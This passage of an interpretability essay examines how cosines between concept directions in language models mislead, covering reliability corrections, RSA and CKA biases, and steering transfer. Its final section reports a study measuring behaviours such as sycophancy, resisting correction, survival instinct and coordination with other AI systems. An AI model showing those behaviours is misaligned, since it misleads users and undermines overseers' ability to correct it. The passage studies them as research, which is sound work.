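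We can calculate how much such an overlap contributes. If two directions have cosines p and q with a nuisance direction and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is pq. In the questionnaire example, p and q are both 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, and their product is 0.2. Two directions that just meet the limit of 0.15 owe at most 0.02 of their cosine to length. If the measured cosine is r, removing the nuisance direction from both leaves a cosine of

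(r − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

For example, if r is 0.5 and both overlaps are 0.6, the remaining cosine is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. This correction handles only nuisances that the researcher has measured. It can also remove too much. If refusals really are shorter than other answers, length may be part of how the model represents them. Researchers should therefore report the cosine both before and after the correction.

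Token position causes similar trouble when the two sides of a contrast end differently, such as one with a question mark and the other with a full stop. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", which are identical until the last word, and recording the activation at that word. However, varying the subject across pairs does not cancel differences between the two final words that are unrelated to mood, such as how common each word is. Extracting the direction again with "cheerful" and "gloomy" would show how much of it depends on the particular words.

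### Concepts that occur together in the examples

Two sets of examples can differ in wording and still overlap in content, because texts that express one concept often express the other. Suppose each activation is xu₁ + yu₂, where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors at right angles, and x and y are 1 if the corresponding concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the second concept is present in 70% of the examples that have the first and in 30% of those that lack it. The difference in means for the first concept is then

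v₁ = u₁ + (0.7 − 0.3)u₂ = u₁ + 0.4u₂

If concept 1 is likewise present in 70% of the examples with concept 2 and 30% of those without it, then v₂ = u₂ + 0.4u₁. The dot product of v₁ and v₂ is 0.8 and each has a squared length of 1.16, so their cosine is 0.69, even though the model represents the two concepts at right angles. If we swap the 70% and the 30% for both concepts, the cosine is −0.69.

Erogullari and colleagues, who define entanglement by the cosine itself, found this pattern in their classifiers of celebrity photographs. They fitted a direction to each of the 40 attributes with a method that, for yes-or-no labels, gives the same direction as a difference in means. Beards and moustaches, which often appear together, had similar directions, while moustaches and make-up, which rarely appear together, had opposing directions. The cosines and the correlations between the labels showed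 the same two groups of attributes, one common in pictures of men and the other in pictures of women.

The team then adjusted all 40 directions together, penalizing every nonzero cosine between two directions. After 300 rounds, the directions were nearly orthogonal but still separated photographs with an attribute from those without it almost as well as before. The team measured this separation by AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the attribute scores higher along the direction than a random one without it. The AUROC rose for some attributes, such as pale skin, and fell for others, such as youth.

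They also steered an image generator with the original and adjusted directions. The original necktie direction added moustaches and glasses along with the tie, while the adjusted one added the tie and changed the face much less. The adjusted directions also did better in a test with artificial marks planted in the photographs.

These results show that researchers can find orthogonal directions that identify the same attributes even when two extracted directions have a high cosine. They don't establish that the classifiers store beards and moustaches at right angles, because the penalty pushes the directions apart, and a space with far more dimensions than concepts contains many directions that pick out nearly the same photographs. The necktie experiment is more informative about function, because it shows that the generator can add a tie without a moustache. But its evidence is selected images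 rather than counts, and it did not test whether training had created or strengthened a link.

We can test whether the similarity comes from the examples by recomputing the directions on a balanced set, with equal numbers of photographs that have both attributes, only the first, only the second, and neither. In the calculation above, balancing the set changes 0.4 to 0, which makes the cosine 0 as well. If the measured cosine remains high, the similarity more likely comes from the classifier itself.

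In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write thousands of descriptions for each of 16 concepts and extracted directions from three language models, including two versions of Llama 2. In the Llama 2 models, the direction for islands was closer to those for birds and fish than to those for insects and cats. The researchers interpret such patterns as evidence that the models have learned how things are related in the world. The pattern could also arise because a description of an island is more likely to mention birds or fish than cats. Leaving out the island descriptions that mention animals would help distinguish the two explanations.

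### Sampling noise

A direction from a small number of examples also contains chance differences between them. We can write two estimated directions as a + e and b + f, where a and b are the directions that unlimited examples would give, and e and f are independent errors. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are usually close to right angles with each other and with a and b. The dot product therefore stays near a · b, but the errors make both vectors longer. As a result,

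measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_a R_b), where R_a = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e‖²)

R_a is the reliability of the first direction, the fraction of its squared length that is signal. R_b is the same for the second.

We can measure reliability by extracting the same direction twice from separate examples. The two estimates, a + e and a + e′, have a dot product of about ‖a‖² and squared lengths of about ‖a‖² + ‖e‖², so the cosine between them is about R_a. If we split one set of examples in half, the estimate from each half has twice the noise variance of the estimate from the whole set. When the two half-set estimates have a cosine of r, the reliability of the whole set is 2r/(1 + r) (the Spearman–Brown correction). For example, a cosine of 0.5 between halves means a reliability of 0.67 for the whole set.

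*The Illusion of Robustness*, a 2026 study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, uses both formulas for correlations. It found that each model's pattern of changes was fairly reproducible, and so concluded that noise alone did not explain the near-zero correlations between models. The same check is needed before treating a near-zero cosine as evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

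Scherbakov and colleagues report that, with 8 stories on each side, two independent estimates of the same concept direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.6, and independent estimates of each concept's direction have a cosine of 0.43, the measured cosine between the two concepts is 0.6 × 0.43, or about 0.26.

With 128 stories, agreement rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. This matches the noise formula, by which sixteen times as many stories should cut the noise variance to a sixteenth and raise a reliability of 0.43 to 0.92. With 500 stories in each half, agreement was above 0.99, so noise has almost no effect on cosines between directions from their full set.

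Good classification does not guarantee a reliable direction. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from only 8 stories, and these had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories. In one of the models that Said and colleagues tested, a classifier identified the sentiment of Yoruba messages with an accuracy of 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. But difference-in-means directions computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.101.

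Noise especially matters when researchers compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because training can change the reliabilities. Suppose the true cosine between two concept directions is 0.5 in both models. In the base model, the signal and the noise in each direction have the same length, so both reliabilities are 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the measured cosine is 0.25. If training doubles the length of both signals without turning them and leaves the noise unchanged, the reliabilities become 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the measured cosine rises to 0.40.

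A researcher who looked only at the two measured cosines would conclude that training had brought the concepts closer together. If the true cosine were −0.5, the measured one would go from −0.25 to −0.40, and training would seem to have made the concepts more opposed. Even if only one signal doubled, the size of the measured cosine would grow from 0.25 to 0.32. Dividing each measured cosine by √(R_a R_b) corrects for this and gives 0.5 for both models in the first example. Training made the concepts stand out more but did not change the angle between them.

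The correction works poorly when reliability is low, because the estimate of reliability is then unstable. For the Yoruba direction with a cosine of 0.101 between halves, other splits of the same topics gave values from −0.117 to 0.275, and the formula has no meaning for a negative reliability. In such cases, collecting more examples is better than correcting the cosine. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, compares directions for false negatives and false positives. It interprets the cosine between them relative to the agreement between half-samples instead of dividing by that agreement.

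The formula also assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. Said and colleagues compared directions from original Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from the same messages after translation into English and back. In all 15 comparisons, the cosine was higher than expected for two noisy estimates of the same direction. The two versions came from the same sentences, so they shared many of their accidental features. If the directions for two concepts are estimated from some of the same texts, their shared errors can also raise the cosine, and dividing by the reliabilities will raise it further.

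Using separate examples for the two directions avoids this problem only if the researcher splits them by topic rather than by sentence. For this reason, Said and colleagues kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half. Even then, reliability shows only that a direction is reproducible. The Yoruba direction, for example, was reliable but mostly measured length.

### Difference in means or classifier weights

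Researchers also use a probe's weights as a concept direction. A probe is trained to separate the two sets of activations, so, unlike the difference in means, it gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within both sets. Suppose the means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each set is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each difference by the variance and gets (1, 0.25). The cosine between this direction and the difference in means is 0.86.

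Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured the cosine between the difference in means and the weights of a logistic regression classifier, averaged over layers. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest answers overlapped more. They explain that when the two sets of answers overlap, the classifier's weight vector tilts away from the line between the means because this reduces classification errors.

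Two honesty directions with a cosine of 0.80 between them can have very different cosines with a second concept's direction. If the second concept's direction is at right angles to one honesty direction, its cosine with the other could be as high as √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the cosine between the honesty directions were 0.99, the limit would be 0.14.

Two classifiers' weights can even be similar when the differences in means are not. Suppose two concepts each shift a different coordinate, and both coordinates also contain half the noise in a third. The differences in means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are orthogonal. But the best classifier for each concept subtracts half of the third coordinate to cancel the noise, so the weights are (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, 1, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.2, the same as in the questionnaire example, although neither concept shifts the third coordinate. The difference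 in means is therefore more suitable than classifier weights for studying how activations change when a concept is present.

The difference in means also tends to be more reproducible than classifier weights. Said and colleagues found that it agreed better between halves of the data in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations that they could compare. In 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers for each concept on random samples from the same pool of texts, and the cosines between classifiers for the same concept were only about 0.8 to 0.9. The samples partly overlapped, so classifiers trained on entirely separate samples would probably have agreed less.

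Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* that both methods pick up irrelevant features from the examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few features from a large learned list. They kept only the features whose average differed most between the two sets of examples, then recomputed the directions. For most of the six behaviours they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, the best filtered direction steered the model more successfully than the unfiltered one. This filter can remove features that vary at random, but it selects for consistent differences, so it would keep answer polarity, length or a stock phrase if that differed consistently between the two sets.

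## Do RSA and CKA give better evidence than a single cosine?

The cosine between two concept directions is one number from one model, and it can change because of a shared comparison set, a dimension with unusually large values or a small sample. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) use many comparisons to measure how similarly two systems arrange the same items, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version given the same 200 prompts. A score for the whole arrangement cannot show that two particular concepts became linked. But applying the idea behind RSA to a large set of concept directions gives better evidence than one cosine, because we can test whether one pair's similarity changed more than the others'.

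### How the two methods work

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed RSA in 2008 as a way to compare brain recordings with one another and with computer models. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The researcher presents the same N items to both systems and records each system's activation for each item. Within each system, the researcher then calculates the distance between each pair of activations, which gives one table of N(N − 1)/2 distances per system. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. The researcher chooses the distance measure and the type of correlation.

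The researcher never directly compares activations across the two systems, so the systems can have different numbers of dimensions.

CKA uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a matrix with one row per item and one column per entry of the activation, and let Y be the same for the other system. After we subtract each column's mean, linear CKA is

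CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. We can also calculate it from K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between every two items in each system:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

If we write out each of these matrices as one long vector, this score is the cosine between the two vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as a measure of the angle between the matrices.

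### Four items in two models

Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations, with (2, 1) for "horse", (2, −1) for "mouse", (−2, 1) for "bus" and (−2, −1) for "bicycle". The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates large things from small ones. Model B has the same two features but represents size more strongly than kind, with (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) for the same words. The distances are:

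| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| horse, mouse | 2 | 4 |
| bus, bicycle | 2 | 4 |
| horse, bus | 4 | 2 |
| mouse, bicycle | 4 | 2 |
| horse, bicycle | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| mouse, bus | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.16. The Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, is 0.5.

For CKA, the dot products of "horse" with the four words are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in model A, and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in model B. The products of matching entries add up to 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, and the squares in each model add up to 68. The other three words give the same sums, so CKA is 32/68, or about 0.47.

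If we don't subtract their means, the cosine between the two columns of distances is 0.9, which makes the models look almost identical. Distances are never negative, so this cosine is high even when the patterns differ. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) used it as a secondary test when comparing word vectors from early language models with a database of facts. In such a comparison, the change in the score with model size matters more than its level, because a high score alone is weak evidence of similarity.

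Despite the difference in these numbers, RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, as Williams (2024) proves in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. In the example, the squared distance between "horse" and "mouse" in model A is 4, and every row of model A's table of squared distances averages 10. Subtracting the row average and the column average and adding back the overall average gives 4 − 10 − 10 + 10 = −6. Multiplying by −½ gives 3, the dot product that CKA uses. RSA is therefore the same as linear CKA when it uses squared distances, centres them this way, and compares the results with a cosine.

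RSA and CKA usually agree. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between CKA and RSA scores across brain regions and attributes the differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

### Which changes leave the scores alone

Suppose a third model stores size in the first coordinate and kind in the second, but otherwise matches model A. "Horse" is then (1, 2) and "mouse" is (−1, 2). All distances and dot products are the same as in model A, so RSA and CKA both give 1. Cosines between the models' vectors would not show this match, since the two vectors for "horse" have a cosine of 0.8 and the two for "mouse" have −0.8.

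CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, and adding the same vector to every activation, and so is RSA with ordinary distances. RSA with correlation-based distances can change under a rotation, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

Stretching the space changes both scores, as models A and B show, so RSA and CKA depend on the coordinates just as a cosine does. Kornblith and colleagues accept this dependence because, when there are no more items than dimensions, an invertible matrix can usually turn any set of activations into any other. A measure unaffected by all such changes would then give every comparison the same score.

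A cosine compares two vectors in one space, while CKA and RSA compare how the same items are arranged in two spaces. A high CKA between a base model and its instruction-tuned version means training left the overall arrangement mostly intact. It doesn't show whether two particular concepts are close in either model, or whether training moved them closer.

One pair can change a great deal with little effect on the overall score. Suppose we extract directions for 50 concepts, and their 1,225 pairwise cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Training moves one cosine from 0 to −0.5 and leaves the rest alone. The correlation between the lists of cosines before and after training is still 0.99, even though that one cosine changed by five standard deviations.

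### Testing whether one pair moved more than the rest

To study entanglement, we can keep the table of cosines that RSA would use and look at individual entries instead of the overall correlation. Suppose we want to know whether instruction tuning changed the relation between concepts A and B in particular. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a large set of other concepts in advance, and extract every direction in both models from the same examples, at the same layer and token position.
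2. Calculate the cosine between every two directions in each model, corrected for reliability.
3. Subtract the base model's cosines from the tuned model's to get the change Δ for each pair.
4. Compare the change for A and B with the changes for the other pairs.

The last step needs care because training may turn a single direction relative to everything else. If the refusal direction turns, for example, its cosines with many unrelated concepts may change too. We can remove such shifts by calculating

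s(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − (mean Δ of A's other pairs) − (mean Δ of B's other pairs) + (mean Δ of pairs with neither)

The last term adds back the change common to all pairs, which is subtracted twice because both means include it. Suppose the cosine between A and B fell by 0.30, while A's other cosines fell by 0.20 on average, B's by 0.05 and the remaining ones by 0.02. Then s = −0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07. Most of the fall comes from A's movement relative to all concepts, and only 0.07 of it is specific to A and B.

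To find out whether −0.07 is unusual, we can use a permutation test. We put every other pair of concepts in the place of A and B, calculate s for each, and count the pairs whose s is at least as far from zero. If 60 of 1,225 pairs meet this condition, counting A and B themselves, the p-value is 60/1,225, or about 0.05. A researcher who tests 32 layers and reports the one with the largest s must also use the largest s over the 32 layers for every other pair, so that the comparison is fair.

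The smallest p-value this test can give is one divided by the number of pairs. Three concepts form three pairs, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least seven concepts, which form 21 pairs.

With three concepts we can't calculate s, because every pair includes A or B. Suppose the three cosines change by −0.3 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. If we give A a shift of −0.1, B a shift of −0.2 and C a shift of 0.2, then adding the two shifts in each pair gives all three changes. We can always find three such shifts, so no set of three changes can show that anything happened to one pair in particular.

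With three pairs, correlating the cosines before and after training works no better. Two unrelated lists of three normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

With more concepts, we can test the correlation with a Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the concept labels in one of the two tables, moving rows and columns together, and recalculates the correlation each time. Shuffling the individual cosines instead would make the p-values too small, because each concept contributes to many cosines, so the cosines are not independent.

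The strength of the evidence from a low p-value in the test for one pair depends on the comparison concepts, because the test treats A and B as if they were a random pair from the set. If A is refusal and the other concepts are colours and cities, safety training is far more likely to move A, and subtracting A's average shift removes only part of the difference. The set should therefore include other concepts that the training is likely to affect, such as politeness, caution and honesty. Even then, a low p-value is evidence only of a change in geometry and doesn't establish a functional link.

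### Why unrelated activations can score close to 1

Ordinary CKA is strongly biased upward when there are many dimensions and few items. Random activations are then nearly orthogonal, so the largest entries of K and L are on the diagonal, which holds each activation's dot product with itself. These entries are large whatever the items are, so K and L look alike even when the two sets of activations are unrelated.

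Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for unrelated random data. When both systems have d dimensions and there are n items, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 4,096 dimensions and 50 items, this is 0.99. It would take about 37,000 items to bring the score down to 0.1.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem at sizes common in language-model research. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, unrelated random data had a CKA of 0.976, the value the formula gives. Debiased CKA reduced this to 0.001.

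The debiased version sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces the sum in the numerator of CKA with

[Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + S(K̃)S(L̃) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K̃L̃) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where S(M) is the sum of all entries of M. The two sums in the denominator of CKA change in the same way. The result can range from −1 to 1, and it requires at least four items. For "horse", "mouse", "bus" and "bicycle", it lowers the score from 0.47 to −0.04. RSA largely avoids the problem, because it leaves out each item's distance to itself.

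Murphy and colleagues also tested real data, comparing two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA remained high, and for one kind of recording it did not change. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled data. For correctly matched data, it was slightly positive for one kind of recording and zero for the other. Any study using CKA can easily include this shuffling as a control.

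Debiasing does not correct for recording only some of a system's units, a problem that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. This problem affects brain recordings more than language models, because researchers can record every entry of a model's activation.

Even debiased CKA needs a baseline. Tang and colleagues used 200 questions to compare seven pre-trained language models from several families, none of which derives from another. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.69. With all weights randomized, the mean fell to 0.46. Training therefore makes models more alike, probably because they learn from similar text, so a CKA of 0.7 between two language models does not indicate a special relation between them.

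A second test compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the seven models at layer 18. Debiased CKA averaged 0.80 for two versions of the same model and 0.65 for unrelated models, but the ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning can therefore change a model's overall arrangement about as much as switching to a different model does. This makes it more important to compare a change in the cosine between two concepts with the changes for other concepts.

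### Outliers and dominant directions

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to linear CKA when some activations move and the rest stay put. If one activation of average length moves very far away, the CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

√k / (n − 1)

where n is the number of activations and k is the participation ratio, the number of dimensions they effectively use. For 10,000 activations that effectively use 100 dimensions, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of them have not moved. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues had to move a single activation a long way to get this effect. Moving a whole class of images lowered the score much sooner, even though one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

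The opposite error, a high score despite a real difference, is more relevant to concept directions. CKA multiplies dot products, so a component's weight in the score grows with the square of its variance. Suppose one feature accounts for 50% of the variance in a set of activations and another for 5%, each along its own principal direction. Their weights are proportional to 0.25 and 0.0025. If we delete the weaker feature, the CKA between the activations before and after is at least √(0.25/0.2525), or 0.995. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing low-variance components from real networks barely changed CKA but made probes much less accurate.

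A concept such as refusal may account for only a small share of the variance across ordinary prompts. CKA could then stay near 1 even if safety training had completely reorganised how the model represents refusal.

### The choice of items

Scores also depend on which items the researcher picks. In a simulation, Dujmović and colleagues compared two systems that transform their inputs by different mathematical rules. The systems' geometries were highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles but only weakly correlated on dogs and aeroplanes.

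*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) found the same dependence in practice. It compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, and the similarity between two models often varied from one set to another, especially for pairs with moderate average similarity. Switching from linear CKA to RSA, or to a version of CKA that emphasises near neighbours, made little difference by comparison.

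When the items are concept directions, groups among the concepts can inflate the score. Suppose we compare two models using 25 emotions and 25 cities. In both models, cosines average 0.3 within each group and 0 between the groups. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated in the two models. The correlation between the two tables of cosines is then about 0.69, entirely because both models separate emotions from cities. Calculating the correlation within each group removes this effect.

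### Similar representations, different functions

Two systems can get a high score while working in different ways, although researchers often take a high score as a sign that they work in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues built examples of this by training one network to classify ordinary photographs and another to classify photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and performed at about chance level without it.

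The researchers had placed each category's pixel so that categories close together in the first network's activations also had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks. With other pixel positions, the score was much lower. Similarly, a network that relied on small patches matched recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as well as a normal network did.

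Models with different representations can also compute the same function. If model B uses model A's output layer with the weight on the first coordinate doubled and the weight on the second halved, the two models give identical outputs, although their CKA is 0.47. Conversely, if two copies of model A have different output layers, one that reads kind and one that reads size, they compute different functions although their CKA is 1.

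*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the ways a two-layer linear network can solve the same task. As at the output layer of a language model, an invertible matrix can transform the activations without changing the output if the next weights compensate. Braun, Grant and Saxe arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They similarly rearranged the activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing its answer for any training image.

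They also found that RSA does reflect function when a network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible combination of activations and output weights, because the task and its data then completely determine the similarities between items. But the two kinds of solution produce different similarities between items, so comparing one with the other gives an imperfect score even when both networks compute the same function.

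Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such solutions, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Their proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations with the digit network gave similar results.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical analysis, argues that networks should align closely when they have found minimal solutions to hard tasks. It also proves that ordinary linear CKA between such networks can still be low, because a network can add redundant features, or rescale or duplicate units, which changes how much each component counts. CKA corrected for these differences reaches 1 for networks that match exactly.

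### Features that hardly show

The examples so far involve networks that researchers altered or trained on doctored images, but ordinary training can also separate representation from function. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new strings, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

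Steering worked as well for the weaker feature as for the stronger one. Steering along either feature's difference in means reversed the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the other unchanged, except at extreme strengths.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report RSA comparisons of networks trained on an easy feature, a hard feature, or both. A network trained on both looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another. One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of activations.

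Training order also matters. In the 2024 study, the gap in variance narrowed when the model learned the hard feature first. This could affect comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models. A concept learned in pre-training may account for more of the variance than one learned in safety training, even if both influence behaviour equally.

A different measure would not necessarily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity, and warn that ignoring variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is useful to the calculation but looks meaningless to an observer.

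### What the methods are good for

Few of these critics want to abandon the methods. Davari and colleagues write that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures and being most careful when it is unclear how a model was trained. This is often true of instruction-tuned models, whose developers may publish the weights but not the training data.

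Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network trained on both features shares a calculation with the networks trained on the easy one. The high RSA score reflects this shared calculation but not the rest of the network's function. They also note that encrypted calculation is too slow for most purposes, and that networks trained separately often develop similar representations. Practical limits on what networks can learn and calculate may therefore tie representation to function more closely than the constructed examples suggest. Alternatively, the networks may represent only the easiest features similarly.

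The scores follow behaviour more closely on some datasets than on others. Ciernik and colleagues found that differences in classification accuracy between models were strongly related to CKA on sets of images from a single domain, such as one kind of animal or object. The relation varied widely on mixed sets and was consistently weak on specialised ones, such as medical images.

CKA works well for following one network through training because the architecture, items and layer stay fixed. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) compared each layer of an image classifier with itself at many points over up to 4,000 passes through the data. In some layers, the scores formed blocks that matched stages of learning, such as when the network began to memorise mislabelled or unusual images. They checked the pattern with a second measure based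 on probes.

A researcher could use CKA in the same way to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, layer by layer, on separate sets of prompts. If debiased CKA falls much further in the middle layers for harmful requests than for ordinary questions of similar length, those layers are a sensible place to extract concept directions and run the test on pairs. The test should use fresh examples, because the first set has already influenced the choice of layers.

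## Does the angle between two directions predict what happens when one of them is changed?

To show a functional link, we have to measure causal transfer, which is the effect on behaviour B of steering along the direction for concept A. Researchers have measured both the cosine and the transfer for thousands of pairs of behaviours, and the cosine predicts transfer only weakly. It predicts transfer much better in one study of refusal, in which the researchers had chosen the refusal direction for its measured effect on behaviour.

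### Why the two can differ

Suppose a score f measures how strongly the model shows behaviour B, such as the log-odds that it refuses a request. The later layers compute the output from the activation h at the layer where we steer, so f depends on h. The gradient g is the vector that lists how fast f rises as each coordinate of h increases. If we add a small multiple α of A's direction a, then to first order

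f(h + αa) − f(h) ≈ α(a · g)

The transfer from A to B therefore depends on A's direction, a, and on the gradient of B's score, g. B's direction, b, is not in the formula, so the cosine between a and b predicts the transfer only if g points roughly along b. g may not point along b, because a difference in means measures how activations differ between two sets of texts, while the gradient measures how the later layers respond to a change in the activation.

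For example, let a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and g = (−0.3, 1). The cosine between a and b is 0.8, so the concepts look closely related. Steering along b raises B, because b · g = −0.24 + 0.6 = 0.36. But a · g = −0.3, so steering along a lowers B. This can happen if texts that show B differ from other texts mainly in the first coordinate, while in the later layers the second coordinate increases B and the first slightly reduces it.

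Conversely, steering along a can raise B even when a and b are orthogonal. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and g = (0.5, 1), the cosine between a and b is 0. But a · g = 0.5 and b · g = 1, so steering along a raises B half as much as steering along b does.

We can calculate how close g must be to b for a positive cosine to guarantee a positive transfer. Let c be the cosine between a and b, and q the cosine between b and g, both positive. The transfer is certain to be positive only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to

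c² + q² > 1

If c is 0.8, q must be above 0.6, but in the first example it is 0.34. If c is 0.3, q must be above 0.95, so the gradient must lie within about 17 degrees of B's direction.

The effect of steering along a on B's score can also differ from the effect of steering along b on A's score. Steering along b changes A's score by b · g′ per unit, where g′ is the gradient of A's score. If g′ is (1, 0) in the first example, steering along b raises A's score by 0.8 per unit, while steering along a lowers B's score by 0.3. The cosine between a and b is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict both effects.

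Two directions can be similar even when neither has any effect, because the gradient may be at right angles to both. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Qwen-3.5 9B, steering vectors extracted under different conditions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

Unlike the cosine, a · g does not depend on the coordinates, but the formula is still an approximation. The gradient varies from prompt to prompt, and a large push can move the activation to where the gradient is different.

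### A direct test on seven behaviours

Raj tested how well the cosine predicts transfer in four instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The test covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, willingness to accept correction, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score for a behaviour was the probability of that answer divided by the total probability of both answers, averaged over the questions.

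Raj extracted a difference-in-means direction for each of seven behaviours at seven depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through each model. At each depth, he steered along each direction and measured the other six behaviours, which gives 42 transfers. Across four models and seven depths, there are 28 such sets, or 1,176 transfers. The added vector always had 20% of the average length of an activation at that layer, so differences in transfer did not come from adding a larger vector for some directions.

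Within each set, Raj calculated the rank correlation between the 42 cosines and the 42 transfers, then averaged the 28 results. The average was 0.290, and the averages for the four models ranged from 0.214 to 0.372. When he ignored the signs of the cosines and transfers, the average was 0.042.

Raj used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce these figures. As in a Mantel test, he shuffled the names of the seven behaviours in the table of cosines, using the same order in all 28 sets. Of the 5,040 possible orders, the correct one gave the strongest signed correlation, so the p-value is 1/5,040, or about 0.0002. For the unsigned correlation, about 60% of the orders gave a result at least as strong as the correct one.

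The signed relation is therefore real but weak. If cosines and transfers are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.29 means that, when two pairs of behaviours are compared, the pair with the higher cosine also has the higher transfer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

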